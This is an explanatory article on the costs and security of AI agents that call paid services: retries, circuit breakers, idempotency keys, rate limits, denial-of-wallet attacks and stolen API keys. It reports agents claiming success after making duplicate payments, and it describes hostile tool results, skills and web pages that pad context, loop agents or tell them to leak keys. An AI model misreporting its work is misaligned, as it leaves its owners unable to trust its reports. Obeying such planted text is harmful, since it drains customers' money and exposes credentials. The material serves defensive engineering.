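An agent could easily have three layers that retry failed calls: the client library, the tool server and the agent framework. For example, Google's agent framework has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). If every layer makes four attempts, one tool call can send the service 64 calls. When they all fail, the model receives a single error message that doesn't show the other 63 failures, so retrying is reasonable. If the model issues the tool call five times,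 the service receives 320 calls. At one cent per call, the failed lookup costs $3.20 instead of one cent.

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retrying at a single point for most lightweight operations. If only one of the three layers makes four attempts, five tool calls produce 20 requests instead of 320. The layer closest to the service is usually the best place to retry, because it can read the Retry-After header and doesn't have to redo earlier work. Developers need to switch off retries in the other layers, since client libraries often have them on by default. The host can cut the 20 requests to four by refusing to run the same failed call again until the service recovers.

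### When a service stays down

Retries are useless while a service is down. A circuit breaker is code that stops calls to a failing service and occasionally tests whether it has recovered. It lets calls through when closed and blocks them when open, like an electrical circuit.

*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit breaker for agents that share a model provider. While the breaker is closed, calls pass normally and it tracks the last 20 results. If at least half are errors, it opens and rejects every call immediately. After ten seconds it becomes half-open and lets one test call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens for another ten seconds if it fails.

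If fifty agents each call a service that is down once a second, they send 180,000 useless requests in an hour without a breaker. A breaker with these settings, shared by all the agents, would cut that to about 380, counting the first 20 requests and one test every ten seconds. Each service needs its own breaker, or a search engine outage would also block requests for credit reports.

The Amazon Builders' Library warns that circuit breakers make a system switch between two modes of behaviour, which is hard to test, and that they can delay recovery considerably. It favours a retry quota like the one in AWS's libraries. But that quota never blocks the first attempt at a call, so it doesn't limit an agent that keeps making new calls instead of retrying old ones. A developer who gives agents access to an unreliable service probably needs both a retry quota and a circuit breaker.

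### Payments that may already have gone through

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the host records a timeout. It would have recorded the same timeout if the request had never reached the service. If the host retries, the company may pay $2,400, but if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing.

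An idempotency key, a unique string that identifies one intended operation, solves this problem. The host creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with every retry. The service stores the key with the result, so a retry returns the original confirmation without charging again. Li's simulated billing service copied the rules of the payment company Stripe, which returns an error if a key is reused with a different amount. Services may delete old keys. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the guarantee lasted 24 hours, and a later retry could have created a duplicate.

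Checking the account before paying again does not reliably prevent duplicate payments, because the first request may still be on its way. In Li's tests, when the payment had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5 per cent of episodes. When the first request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models checked, found no payment and sent the request again, creating duplicates in 56 per cent of episodes.

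Li proves that an agent can't rule out duplicate requests by checking records alone unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always resends a lost request within ten minutes. If the original is delayed for eleven minutes instead of lost, the agent sees the same empty records for the first ten, so it resends and both requests take effect. Longer waits help only in part. With delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking completed 84 per cent of tasks without a duplicate. With idempotency keys attached by code around the agent, the figure was 94 per cent, and the average task took a minute and a half.

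Across Li's tests, offering idempotency keys on every operation cut duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key created a duplicate.

Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key alongside an invalid one. When they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the correct key every time. A simpler design is to have the host create and store the key, so the model never has to choose.

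Automatic retries are dangerous for operations without keys. When Li had the software silently retry timeouts and server errors, the share of tasks completed without duplicates fell from 72 to 50 per cent. In 90 per cent of episodes with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task, so its report was little help in finding the duplicate. The services were simulated and Li introduced the faults deliberately, so these percentages don't measure how often real agents pay twice. The results do suggest checking payment records rather than the agent's summary.

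A key also protects only against repeats of the same operation. The agent in the DN42 incident applied its template repeatedly, and if each order had carried a new key, AWS would have treated each as a separate order. The host has to recognise that the orders serve the same purpose and give them the same key.

### Sharing one allowance among many agents

Suppose ten agents share a limit of 60 requests a minute. Nine need two requests a minute each, and the tenth, which is doing bulk research, sends 100. The service receives 118 requests and refuses 58. If the refusals are spread evenly across requests, the other nine agents lose about half their calls because of the tenth.

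Suppose ten agents share a limit of 60 requests a minute. Nine of them need 18 in total, and the tenth, a researcher, could use all the rest. A fixed share of six each protects the nine, but it holds the researcher to six and leaves 36 unused. A better rule guarantees each agent six and lets any agent borrow what the others leave. The nine still get everything they need, and the researcher gets 42. Applying this rule requires tracking every agent's calls, so a gateway is a natural place to do it.

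Anthropic lets customers set separate rate limits for workspaces, which are divisions of an account. In its example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, leaving at least 10,000 for the others to share. But a workspace without its own limit can use the organisation's whole allowance, so protecting every workspace requires a limit on each.

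A queue holds excess calls until they can be sent, so they don't fail. It can also put calls for a waiting user ahead of those for an overnight job. The queue needs a maximum length. If it sends 60 calls a minute and 360 are already waiting, a new call waits six minutes. By then the agent's five-minute prompt cache has expired, which makes the call more expensive. A concurrency limit, which caps the number of unfinished calls, prevents much of this buildup. An agent limited to five, for example, can't add a sixth until one finishes.

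Sharing the model provider's rate limit among agents is especially risky, because an agent can't do anything without its model. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran eleven coding agents at once on a single Anthropic key. Three failed after connection errors, having used about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, though they don't report testing this.

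They then built a scheduler with a queue, concurrency limits and central retries, and tested it on a simulated provider. With ten or more agents, 73 to 100 per cent failed without the scheduler and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. Central retries made the largest difference. Limiting concurrency was not enough on its own, and in one test nine of eleven agents still failed.

These results probably overstate the benefit, because the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, while many real client libraries retry. With the full scheduler, 18 per cent of agents failed in one eleven-agent test and none failed in another run of the same scenario, so small differences between its components mean little. The broader finding is still plausible. If agents retry independently after the same refusal, their combined requests can exceed the limit again.

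Shared limits can also be too broad. AWS offers a mode that slows all of a client's requests when a service throttles any of them, but advises against using it for clients that serve several customers or resources. For such a client, one overloaded database table would slow requests to all the others. Separate limits for each service and customer avoid this.

### What flooding does to the service's operator

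Retries use up the operator's capacity as well as the customer's money. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later, when another 10,100 new requests arrive. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and the number of rejections keeps rising by 100 each second. If the server crashes, its traffic moves to other servers and may overload them too.

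An overloaded service may not recover until traffic falls far below the level at which it began to fail. In another of Google's examples, a service starts to fail at 11,000 requests a second. Once only a tenth of its servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover. A customer's agents can therefore prolong an outage they did not cause if they keep retrying.

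Operators can limit or block clients that send too many requests. Google suggests letting any one client use no more than a quarter of a server's worker threads, which handle requests. Polli and colleagues propose a specific 429 error for request patterns that look unintentional or malicious. The operator may also suspend the client's account. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents, classes an ordinary 429 as recoverable by retrying, but not an account suspension.

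A suspension can do more harm than the original flood because it cuts off every program that uses the account. The finance department would lose its credit checks even if its own software had worked correctly. If a service reports abnormal use, the host should stop all of the agent's calls to that service and alert a person. The host should not let the agent switch to another key, because the service's operator could easily mistake the switch for an attempt to evade the limit.

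## Limiting what a hostile tool or web page can make you spend

An agent can follow every retry rule and still overspend, because other people write much of the text it reads. The company behind a document service, anyone who breaks into that service, or the owner of a web page can use this text to run up the customer's bill (a denial-of-wallet attack) without having the customer's API key.

### How a tool result becomes a recurring charge

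An attacker who controls a tool's results can pad them with useless text, and the host pays for that text again on every later call while it stays in the conversation history. The attacker can also add calls by claiming that the answer continues on another page or needs confirming with another tool. A third method is to ask the model to write at length, since output on Claude Fable 5.2 costs five times as much per token as input.

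Padding and extra calls multiply the cost of an attack. Suppose an agent with a 5,000-token prompt opens a supplier's online catalogue, where every page holds 20,000 tokens and links to the next. After 20 model calls it has processed 3.9 million input tokens, which cost $31.20 on Fable 5.2 without caching. If the host cuts each page to 2,500 tokens, about the length of an ordinary web page, the cost falls to $4.60. Stopping after six calls instead, with the pages uncut, brings it to $2.64, and applying both limits brings it to 54 cents. A working five-minute cache would reduce the cost without either limit to about $4.55, most of it for storing new text, but wouldn't end the attack.

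Zhang and colleagues checked the mechanism in eight sessions with GPT-5.5. The agent had to find a document with a single search tool, whose name and description never changed. When only the first result contained 400 tokens of padding, each of the next three model calls included about 400 extra tokens. When every result contained padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user would not have noticed the problem. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared and the agent still finished. Token counts in two sessions jumped for unknown reasons, leaving only one usable session for the growing excess, but the growth matches the expected increase of about 400 tokens per padded result.

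### Correct answers after thousands of wasted tokens

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built tool servers that return the correct result only after the agent has made several extra calls, each containing a long text that the model must write. An automated search refined the server's wording until the agents reliably complied. The researchers tested this on six models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, with 464 questions from ToolBench and BFCL, two benchmarks of tool use.

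In the most extreme case, Mistral Large on BFCL, average output rose from 87 tokens a question to 57,255, 658 times as many. At Fable 5.2's output price, the cost per question would rise from a third of a cent to $2.29. The ratio is so high largely because the starting figure is small. Seed-32B produced even more tokens under attack on ToolBench, 85,037, but that was only 66 times its normal 1,298.

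Most answers stayed correct under attack. On ToolBench, Llama 3.3 answered 98.1 per cent of questions correctly without the attack. Under attack, it both wrote the long output and answered correctly in 96.2 per cent of cases. The gap was wider for other models, up to 19 percentage points. This gap overstates the loss of accuracy, because the second figure counts runs as failures if the agent answered correctly but didn't write the long output.

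A company that checks only final answers would therefore miss most of this. Zhou and colleagues gave full transcripts to two models trained to spot unsafe content, and separately prompted the agent's own model to watch for suspicious behaviour. Each method flagged fewer than 3 per cent of attacks, presumably because the text ran up costs without containing anything dangerous. Running a checking model also costs money, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes hostile content that traps such a model in a long loop of reasoning.

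These tests ran in a simulator, with fixed tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar scheme in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It hid the scheme in a skill, an installable file of instructions for a procedure. OpenClaw's agents can run programs, and the models soon wrote short scripts to produce the required text instead of writing it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than 1,273 tokens, but its input still reached 16.4 times the normal amount because the host resent the growing history at every step.

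| Model | Normal cost per request | Cost at the strongest setting | Increase in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 16.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.1 times |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to return the right answer at that setting, so the user would have paid a dollar without getting it. The costs are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues charged cached text at the full price. Caching would help Gemini's customers less than the others, because Gemini's uncached input rose sixteenfold along with the rest of its input, while the other two models' uncached input rose by only 50 to 65 per cent.

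### Why 14,293 times the input cost only $3.40

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues covers 243 runs on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. The attacks ranged from constant padding to results that start small and grow once the agent is well into the task. In the worst run, total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Yet among the 78 sessions that had a list price, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40 and the median attack session cost 72 cents. Nine of the 78 sessions were harmless, and the most expensive of those cost 2.5 cents.

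The ratio is so large because of what it divides by. For a session of N calls with inputs of p₁ to p_N tokens, it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

The first call is usually the shortest because no tool has returned anything yet. If it contains 100 tokens, 14,293 times that is about 1.4 million tokens, which cost $2.86 at $2 per million. Harmless work can also produce a high ratio. GPT-4o sessions with no attack reached 209, and the 500-call run used earlier to explain retained history would reach 25,450, well above any of the attacks.

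Comparing the dollar amounts is more useful, but the harmless sessions had a different task from the attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which every session had four turns and four tool calls. Constant padding raised the cost by 25 per cent with one provider and 31 per cent with another, while padding that grew on a schedule raised it by 19 and 24 per cent. The attack that starts small added nothing with one provider and cost 12 per cent less than harmless work with the other, probably because the session ended before the results had grown.

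Fixing the number of turns removes most of the attacker's power. In the main experiment, attacks that lasted more turns tended to reach higher input ratios. Constant padding was the most expensive attack on average, but it did little against Llama 3.3, where all nine sessions ended within two turns and the ratio averaged 23. The slower attack kept the same model working and averaged 386.

Neither 31 per cent nor $3.40 is an upper limit, because the 243 runs averaged only about six turns each, and a host that allows hundreds can lose far more. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, allowed up to 1,000 turns. They gave a coding agent 44 ordinary tools and 14 that kept sending it on to another tool or back to an earlier one. On seven programming problems, average token use rose by 5.5 to 142.4 times, depending on the model. GLM-4.6 used an average of 33.8 million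 tokens per problem, which would cost about $270 at Fable 5.2's input price without caching.

The loops also caused some tasks to fail. With a simpler agent, three of the models solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test. Lee and colleagues then blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which models often use to begin another round of reasoning. Token use still rose sharply, because the extra tokens came from the number of calls rather than the length of any one step.

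Many of the models in these studies are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and most of those in the looping experiment date from 2025. Newer models are also vulnerable. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), whose test models include Claude Sonnet 5, raised the number of API requests by up to 94 times on selected tasks, in a setting where a paying customer supplies both the prompt and the tool. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2. A stronger model may be better at detecting that a tool is making it do useless work, but it can also continue a pointless task for longer, so its owner has no reason to relax the limits.

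### Four checks before each model call

After a tool returns a result, the host must decide whether to send it to the model. Zhang and colleagues put four checks at this point. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions, and the table gives the moderate limits.

| Check | Moderate limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens in one call and 50,000 in the session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth also exceeds 2,000 tokens |
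| Tool calls | Five tool-using turns in a row, three calls in one turn and 15 calls in total |
| Cumulative cost | $0.10 in model charges |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and all three versions stopped every one. The growth check acted first in 40 of them, often on the second turn. Without it, most types of attack ran until the fourth to sixth turn and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another check stopped them.

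A recording can't react to a defence, so the researchers also wrote seven artificial sequences, six of which stay below the growth limit. The moderate checks stopped these too, the most expensive after it had spent 10.5 cents. That sequence exceeded the 10-cent limit because the cost check counts a call's charge only after the call finishes. Reserving each call's maximum cost beforehand would prevent this. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two.

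False alarms are the harder problem. The growth check interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both with a very short first prompt, but it would also have interrupted the supplier task described at the beginning. That task starts with 2,000 tokens, and reading three web pages adds 7,700, nearly four times as many. If the growth check had let the task continue, the cost check would have stopped it one call later, with model charges at 19.5 cents and the $12 for credit reports not counted. These limits suit short tasks on cheap models, and anyone who adopts the checks has to set new limits from a record of the agent's normal runs.

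Requiring a minimum size for the first prompt in the growth calculation removed both false alarms and raised the share of an attack that got through only from 4 to 5 per cent. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt also caught all six types of attack without a false alarm, but it acted after 4.7 turns on average instead of 2.3 and let through 26 per cent. The ceiling may still suit a small team, because it is a single number that everyone understands, provided that the team's agents never need long prompts.

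The fixed limit on tool calls did much worse. It allowed only five tool-using turns in a row, so it interrupted all 60 of the long legitimate workflows in the test, which took 8 to 12 steps. A higher limit would let them finish but would also give an attacker more turns. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that prolong an agent's reasoning, describes the same trade-off for budgets in general, in which tight budgets cut off valid long work and loose ones let slow attacks through. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, token caps and call limits reduced the cost of an attack but did not prevent it, because the agent tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

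Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the limit on turns applies only when the history is also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four checks together still stopped all 41 attacks. These results are encouraging but not independent evidence, because the researchers had used those workflows to design the rule. On 12 new workflows, with a budget that grew as the agent made progress, no check interrupted a run, and the agent completed nine of them.

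The 10-cent cost limit still stopped 7 of the 60. In a separate test of 24 workflows with ten steps each, it stopped nine, every time after the ninth step, so the owner had paid for nearly all the work and got no answer. When the host verified the agent's progress and raised the limit to 13 and then 16 cents, the agent completed 22 workflows instead of 13. The researchers acknowledge that the extra money alone might explain the improvement, which would mean that 10 cents was too little for the job.

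### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Checks can only stop a run, whereas shortening the history lets it continue and makes each later call cheaper, whether the excess text is hostile or merely long. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on small tasks, using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B (hosted by Groq) and Mistral Small 4.

| Policy | What the host sends of earlier tool results | Tasks completed when earlier results mattered (of 12, per provider) |
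|---|---|---|
| Keep | The full text | At least 10 |
| Delete | A marker showing where each result was | 2 |
| Compress | A short list of facts, which the host extracts by fixed rules | 10 and 11 |

On tasks where each new result repeated the earlier facts, keeping all earlier results cost 22 per cent more than deleting them and 21 per cent more than compressing them on Groq. On Mistral, the figures were 36 and 30 per cent. Compression therefore saved nearly as much as deletion and kept the information the agent needed. The saving was about a hundredth of a cent per session, because each task had only three steps and each result was about two kilobytes. It would be much larger in a run of several hundred calls.

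The tasks were also easy to compress because they asked for things like a sum or a sorted list, and a program can extract the relevant figures without interpreting the text. In the supplier task, the host could keep each company's name, registration number and price and drop the rest of the page. It couldn't do the same with a contract, in which any clause may matter. The host could ask a model to summarize the contract, but that requires another call, and a hostile document can influence what the summary includes. It may be safer to save the full text outside the history and let the agent reopen one passage at a time.

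### When a single call is the expensive one

A request for 1,000 high-resolution images is one tool call with a few words of input, so it can pass every check on prompt size, growth and number of calls. To stop it, a rule has to examine what the agent asks the tool to do. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) describes such rules for a gateway built at IBM, where the rules limit values such as the number of records, the length of a video or the radius of a map search.

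Writing these rules by hand is tedious because tools use different names for the same thing, such as "limit", "maxResults" and "count" for the number of results. Before deployment, AEGIS has a language model translate the names into a common vocabulary so an administrator can reuse one rule for many tools. Load tests then show how high each value can go before the tool starts to fail. These thresholds protect the tool's server, not the customer's budget, so a company worried about its bill would have to choose lower ones. AEGIS also lets a call through unchecked if it has no translation for that tool, but refusing such calls is a safer default when they cost money.

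Hostile requests can also fill a host's memory or disk. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws of this kind in 16 of them. The attacker in their study is a user who types ordinary-looking requests. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to roughly 300 megabytes. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full.

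This kind of attack stops the agent without adding much to the model bill, though it could raise the cloud bill of a company whose storage expands automatically. Luo and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4.1, which is now old. The model's age matters less here than in the other studies because the flaws are in the surrounding software, so the files would stay on the disk even with a newer model.

### Who should install the limits

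Few tool servers contain limits of their own. Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of public code repositories for MCP servers and the software that carries their messages, and audited all the code in 95 of them. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit. Nine limited steps or repeated calls, seven the rate of requests, five the amount of text, and one the cost. Some had more than one kind, but none had all four.

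The researchers also searched part of the code in 3,830 repositories and found a safeguard in 1.9 per cent. That figure is far too low, because the same partial search missed 16 of the 17 safeguards that the full audit found. The full audit also can't detect limits that a company sets outside the code, such as in a gateway. An earlier study by the security company EnkryptAI, cited by Priya and colleagues, looked for actual weaknesses. It found that 15 per cent of 1,000 MCP servers were open to resource exhaustion, and that some of those would fail after a single malicious request.

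The audit shows that a host can't rely on tool servers to limit themselves, and a hostile server certainly won't. It doesn't show how many hosts have their own limits, which matters more because the host decides what the model receives next.

Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the model providers Mistral and Groq, to LangChain and LlamaIndex, which make software for building agents, and to the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, a library that connects Python programs to MCP tools. The SDK's maintainers closed the report, replying that the SDK does not feed tool results back to the model and that limiting how they return is the host application's job. The other reports were still under review when the paper appeared.

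The maintainers are right that the decision happens outside their library, which delivers a result but has no part in the next prompt or the bill. Zhang and colleagues also assign the checks to the host, so the two sides disagree more about whether the library has a problem to fix than about the design. A model provider is no better placed than the library to run these checks, because it can count tokens but can't tell whether the task still needs them.

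This leaves the work to whoever assembles the host, often a developer who has never heard of the attack. Agent frameworks could help by setting modest limits by default, since many of them build the next prompt for the developer. A developer who can't find such limits in the framework's settings should assume there are none.

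## Keeping API keys away from the agent and from thieves

Limits in the agent host don't stop a thief who copies the API key and calls the service from another computer. The remedy is to keep the key out of any place where a thief, or an agent the thief has influenced, could read it.

### Where keys leak

| Place | How the key gets there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A developer writes it into the program | Anyone who can open the code, including old versions; every visitor, if the code is part of a web page |
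| Configuration file | A developer follows a tool's setup guide | Anyone with a copy of the file, and the agent itself if it can open files |
| Environment variable | The operating system passes it to the host at start-up | The host, the programs it starts, and anyone who takes control of them |
| Model's context (the text the model receives) | The agent opens a settings file, or a user pastes the key into a message | The model provider and anyone who can read the saved conversation |
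| Logs | Software records a whole request or error message | Staff, outside monitoring companies and intruders with access to the logs |
| Tool arguments | The model copies the key into a tool call | Whoever runs the tool |
| Malicious package or skill | A developer installs it | Its author, who can collect every key within the program's reach |

Leaks in public code are the easiest to count, because anyone can search it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, scans the changes that developers publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81 per cent more than the year before. The number of published changes grew by 43 per cent, so more coding explains only part of the increase. The number of leaked credentials of all kinds grew by 34 per cent, to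 about 28.65 million, so leaks per change fell slightly.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 still worked. The number of working secrets is probably higher, because many kinds can't be tested automatically. About a third of the confirmed ones were for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search or read the web. Popular setup guides are partly to blame, because they often tell developers to put the key directly in the file.

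Private code is no safer than public code once an intruder or an agent can read it. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. About 28 per cent of the leaks it recorded began outside code, in places such as Slack messages and Jira tickets. An agent that searches a company's chat for an answer may therefore retrieve an employee's key.

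Environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, keep keys out of shared code. Google recommends them in its instructions for its Gemini language models. But a program normally passes its environment to any program it starts, so an agent that can run commands may be able to print the key into its own context. Attackers also look for keys there. Microsoft (2026) describes malicious code that read the environment of LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, picked out the values that looked like keys or passwords, and sent them to the attackers.

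Once a key is in the model's context, the host sends it to the model provider with every call. A hostile web page can then contain instructions to include the key in a search query or a tool call. Telling the model never to reveal the key is weak protection, because it fails if the model follows even one such instruction.

Logs can preserve a key long after the agent's run ends. Some services accept the key in a web address, and web servers commonly record full addresses. In break-ins that Google investigated, intruders searched logs, code and databases for more credentials (David, *LLMjacking*, 2026).

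Malicious packages can collect keys from several of these places at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a criminal group that published altered copies of MCP servers. The group's credential-stealing program hid files in folders such as .claude and .cursor, where they looked like ordinary files from AI coding tools.

GitGuardian also studied 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2.0, an attack that spread through software packages. The machines held 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies of each. A developer who deletes a key from one file has probably missed several other copies.

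### Why a stolen model key pays so quickly

LLMjacking is the use or resale of a victim's access to language models through stolen credentials or exposed endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests). A thief with a stolen language-model key can start selling access at once, and the provider supplies the machines. Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, but that requires them to start machines, avoid detection and turn computing time into money over several days, according to InfoQ.

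Mining is also easier to notice than stolen model calls, because it keeps the victim's processors unusually busy. Stolen calls run on the provider's machines and look much like the customer's own. Research covered by MSSP Alert in 2024 drew this contrast and described an attack that left its victim owing $30,000 after three hours.

The sums have since grown. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases that its Mandiant consultancy handled this year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the main figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. These are the worst cases, and companies with small losses are less likely to hire Mandiant, so the figures don't show what a typical victim pays.

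*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, leaving the victim owing nearly $1 million. If the whole bill came from those calls, they cost just under $2 each and about $125,000 an hour. A thief would have to rent 62,500 machines at $2 an hour to run up charges that fast. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, $2 pays for 250,000 input tokens, so many of the calls probably had very long prompts.

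The security company CrowdStrike reported an even faster burst of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes on hijacked access, according to Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (2026). At that rate, about 1,700 requests a second, an alert that takes five minutes to reach a person would arrive after the burst had ended.

The attacker in the $1 million case was supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. According to Markovic, a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google infers that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise argues that resellers in general can't make money by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount.

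Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in what this one victim lost. Its customers pay a flat fee and have no reason to limit their use, so the victim's loss can be far larger than the thief's income. Stealing a key may therefore be worthwhile for a thief even when the resale price is very low.

Thieves check that a key works before using it. One group collected keys from public GitHub code and tested each by asking a model for a single token of output. On Fable 5.2, that token would cost 0.004 cents, far too little to set off a spending alert. According to David, the victim's detection tools also missed the tests.

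Most often, though, the thieves got in with stolen cloud credentials. In several cases they switched on model services that the victim had never activated, as Sugue reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), so even a company that didn't use AI could become a victim. One attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid controls, and watched the billing page to measure the damage. Cancelling the first stolen key would not have stopped this attacker, who could create new accounts.

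### Keys that gained new powers

For more than a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys were not secrets. A shop that wanted a map on its website pasted the key into the page's code, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key mainly to identify which customer's project the map requests belonged to.

Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written for the security company Truffle Security, that these keys could become dangerous without their owners changing them. Suppose the shop published its map key in 2023, and a colleague now switches on the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea. Unless someone has restricted the key to maps, it can now also make paid Gemini calls and open files that the company has uploaded to Gemini. Google gave no warning when keys gained this access.

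Truffle Security searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Some belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. One was on a Google product's website, where it had been visible since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug a week later, after Leon supplied examples from Google's own sites.

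The Hacker News reports a Reddit user's claim that a stolen Google Cloud key led to $82,314.44 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026. The user normally spent $180 a month, so two days cost as much as about 38 years of ordinary use. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) lists this case among the flaw's consequences, along with a developer's $1 million bill and a small-business owner's $10,000 bill. All three figures come from the victims. The Reddit user's account is better evidence of how much a stolen Gemini key can cost than of whether the thief found the key on a web page.

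Google has since closed the gap in stages. On 19 June 2026, according to Google (2026), the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys, which work with every API active in their project. An old, unrestricted map key therefore no longer works with Gemini. Google planned to reject all older "standard" keys in September, even those restricted to Gemini. In early September its documentation still described this as a future step, so anyone with an old key should test it rather than assume it no longer works.

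The replacement is an "authorisation key", which belongs to a single service account (an identity for a program) and works only with Gemini by default. Google says it can quickly block these keys when it detects a leak. The new design prevents a map key from gaining access to Gemini, but anyone who copies an authorisation key can still use it, because it is a fixed string.

A changed default also made a theft worse on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for one day. The team had tested a chatbot with its existing access keys, and attackers extracted the keys from a rented machine and used them to call Claude models.

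The chatbot was supposed to use Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and the expected bill was under $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had stopped requiring customers to enable each model, so every model was available by default. Limiting the keys to Haiku would have stopped the thieves from using the expensive models, though they could still have made many cheap calls.

Companies usually decide how carefully to guard a key when they create it, but that decision goes out of date, as happened with the map keys and the Bedrock keys. Someone needs to recheck existing keys whenever the company activates a new service or the provider changes what a key allows.

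### Replacing keys that never expire

The first job is to find every key without an expiry date and cancel those that nobody needs. The provider has to stop accepting the key, because deleting it from the code still leaves it in old versions of the files, and a thief may already have a copy. Of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a key will break a running program.

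Google's checklist for a suspected leak is to create a new key, move the programs to it, and disable the old key once the new one works. This avoids an outage but gives a thief more time. If the thief is running up charges of $125,000 an hour, ten minutes of checking would cost about $20,800, so an owner who can see a theft in progress may prefer to disable the old key immediately and accept the outage.

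A short-lived credential should replace the fixed key wherever the service supports one. The program proves its identity to an issuer and receives a token that expires after a short period, such as 15 minutes, and then must request another. On AWS, a machine can have a role that supplies temporary credentials automatically, so the agency in the Bedrock case did not need to keep fixed keys on its machine. For programs that run elsewhere, workload identity federation lets a cloud provider accept another system's proof of identity and issue a temporary credential. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, recommends federation over fixed keys for calls between servers.

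The same approach can work for tools. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* suggests that the software connecting to an MCP server should obtain a token when it needs one and keep it in a vault, a protected store for credentials. The configuration file would contain only a reference to the token, so anyone who copied the file would not get a key.

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but not how fast they can spend money with it. At the spending rate in the Jet Night case, a 15-minute token could still cost its owner about $31,000. A thief who controls the machine can also request new tokens, as the program does.

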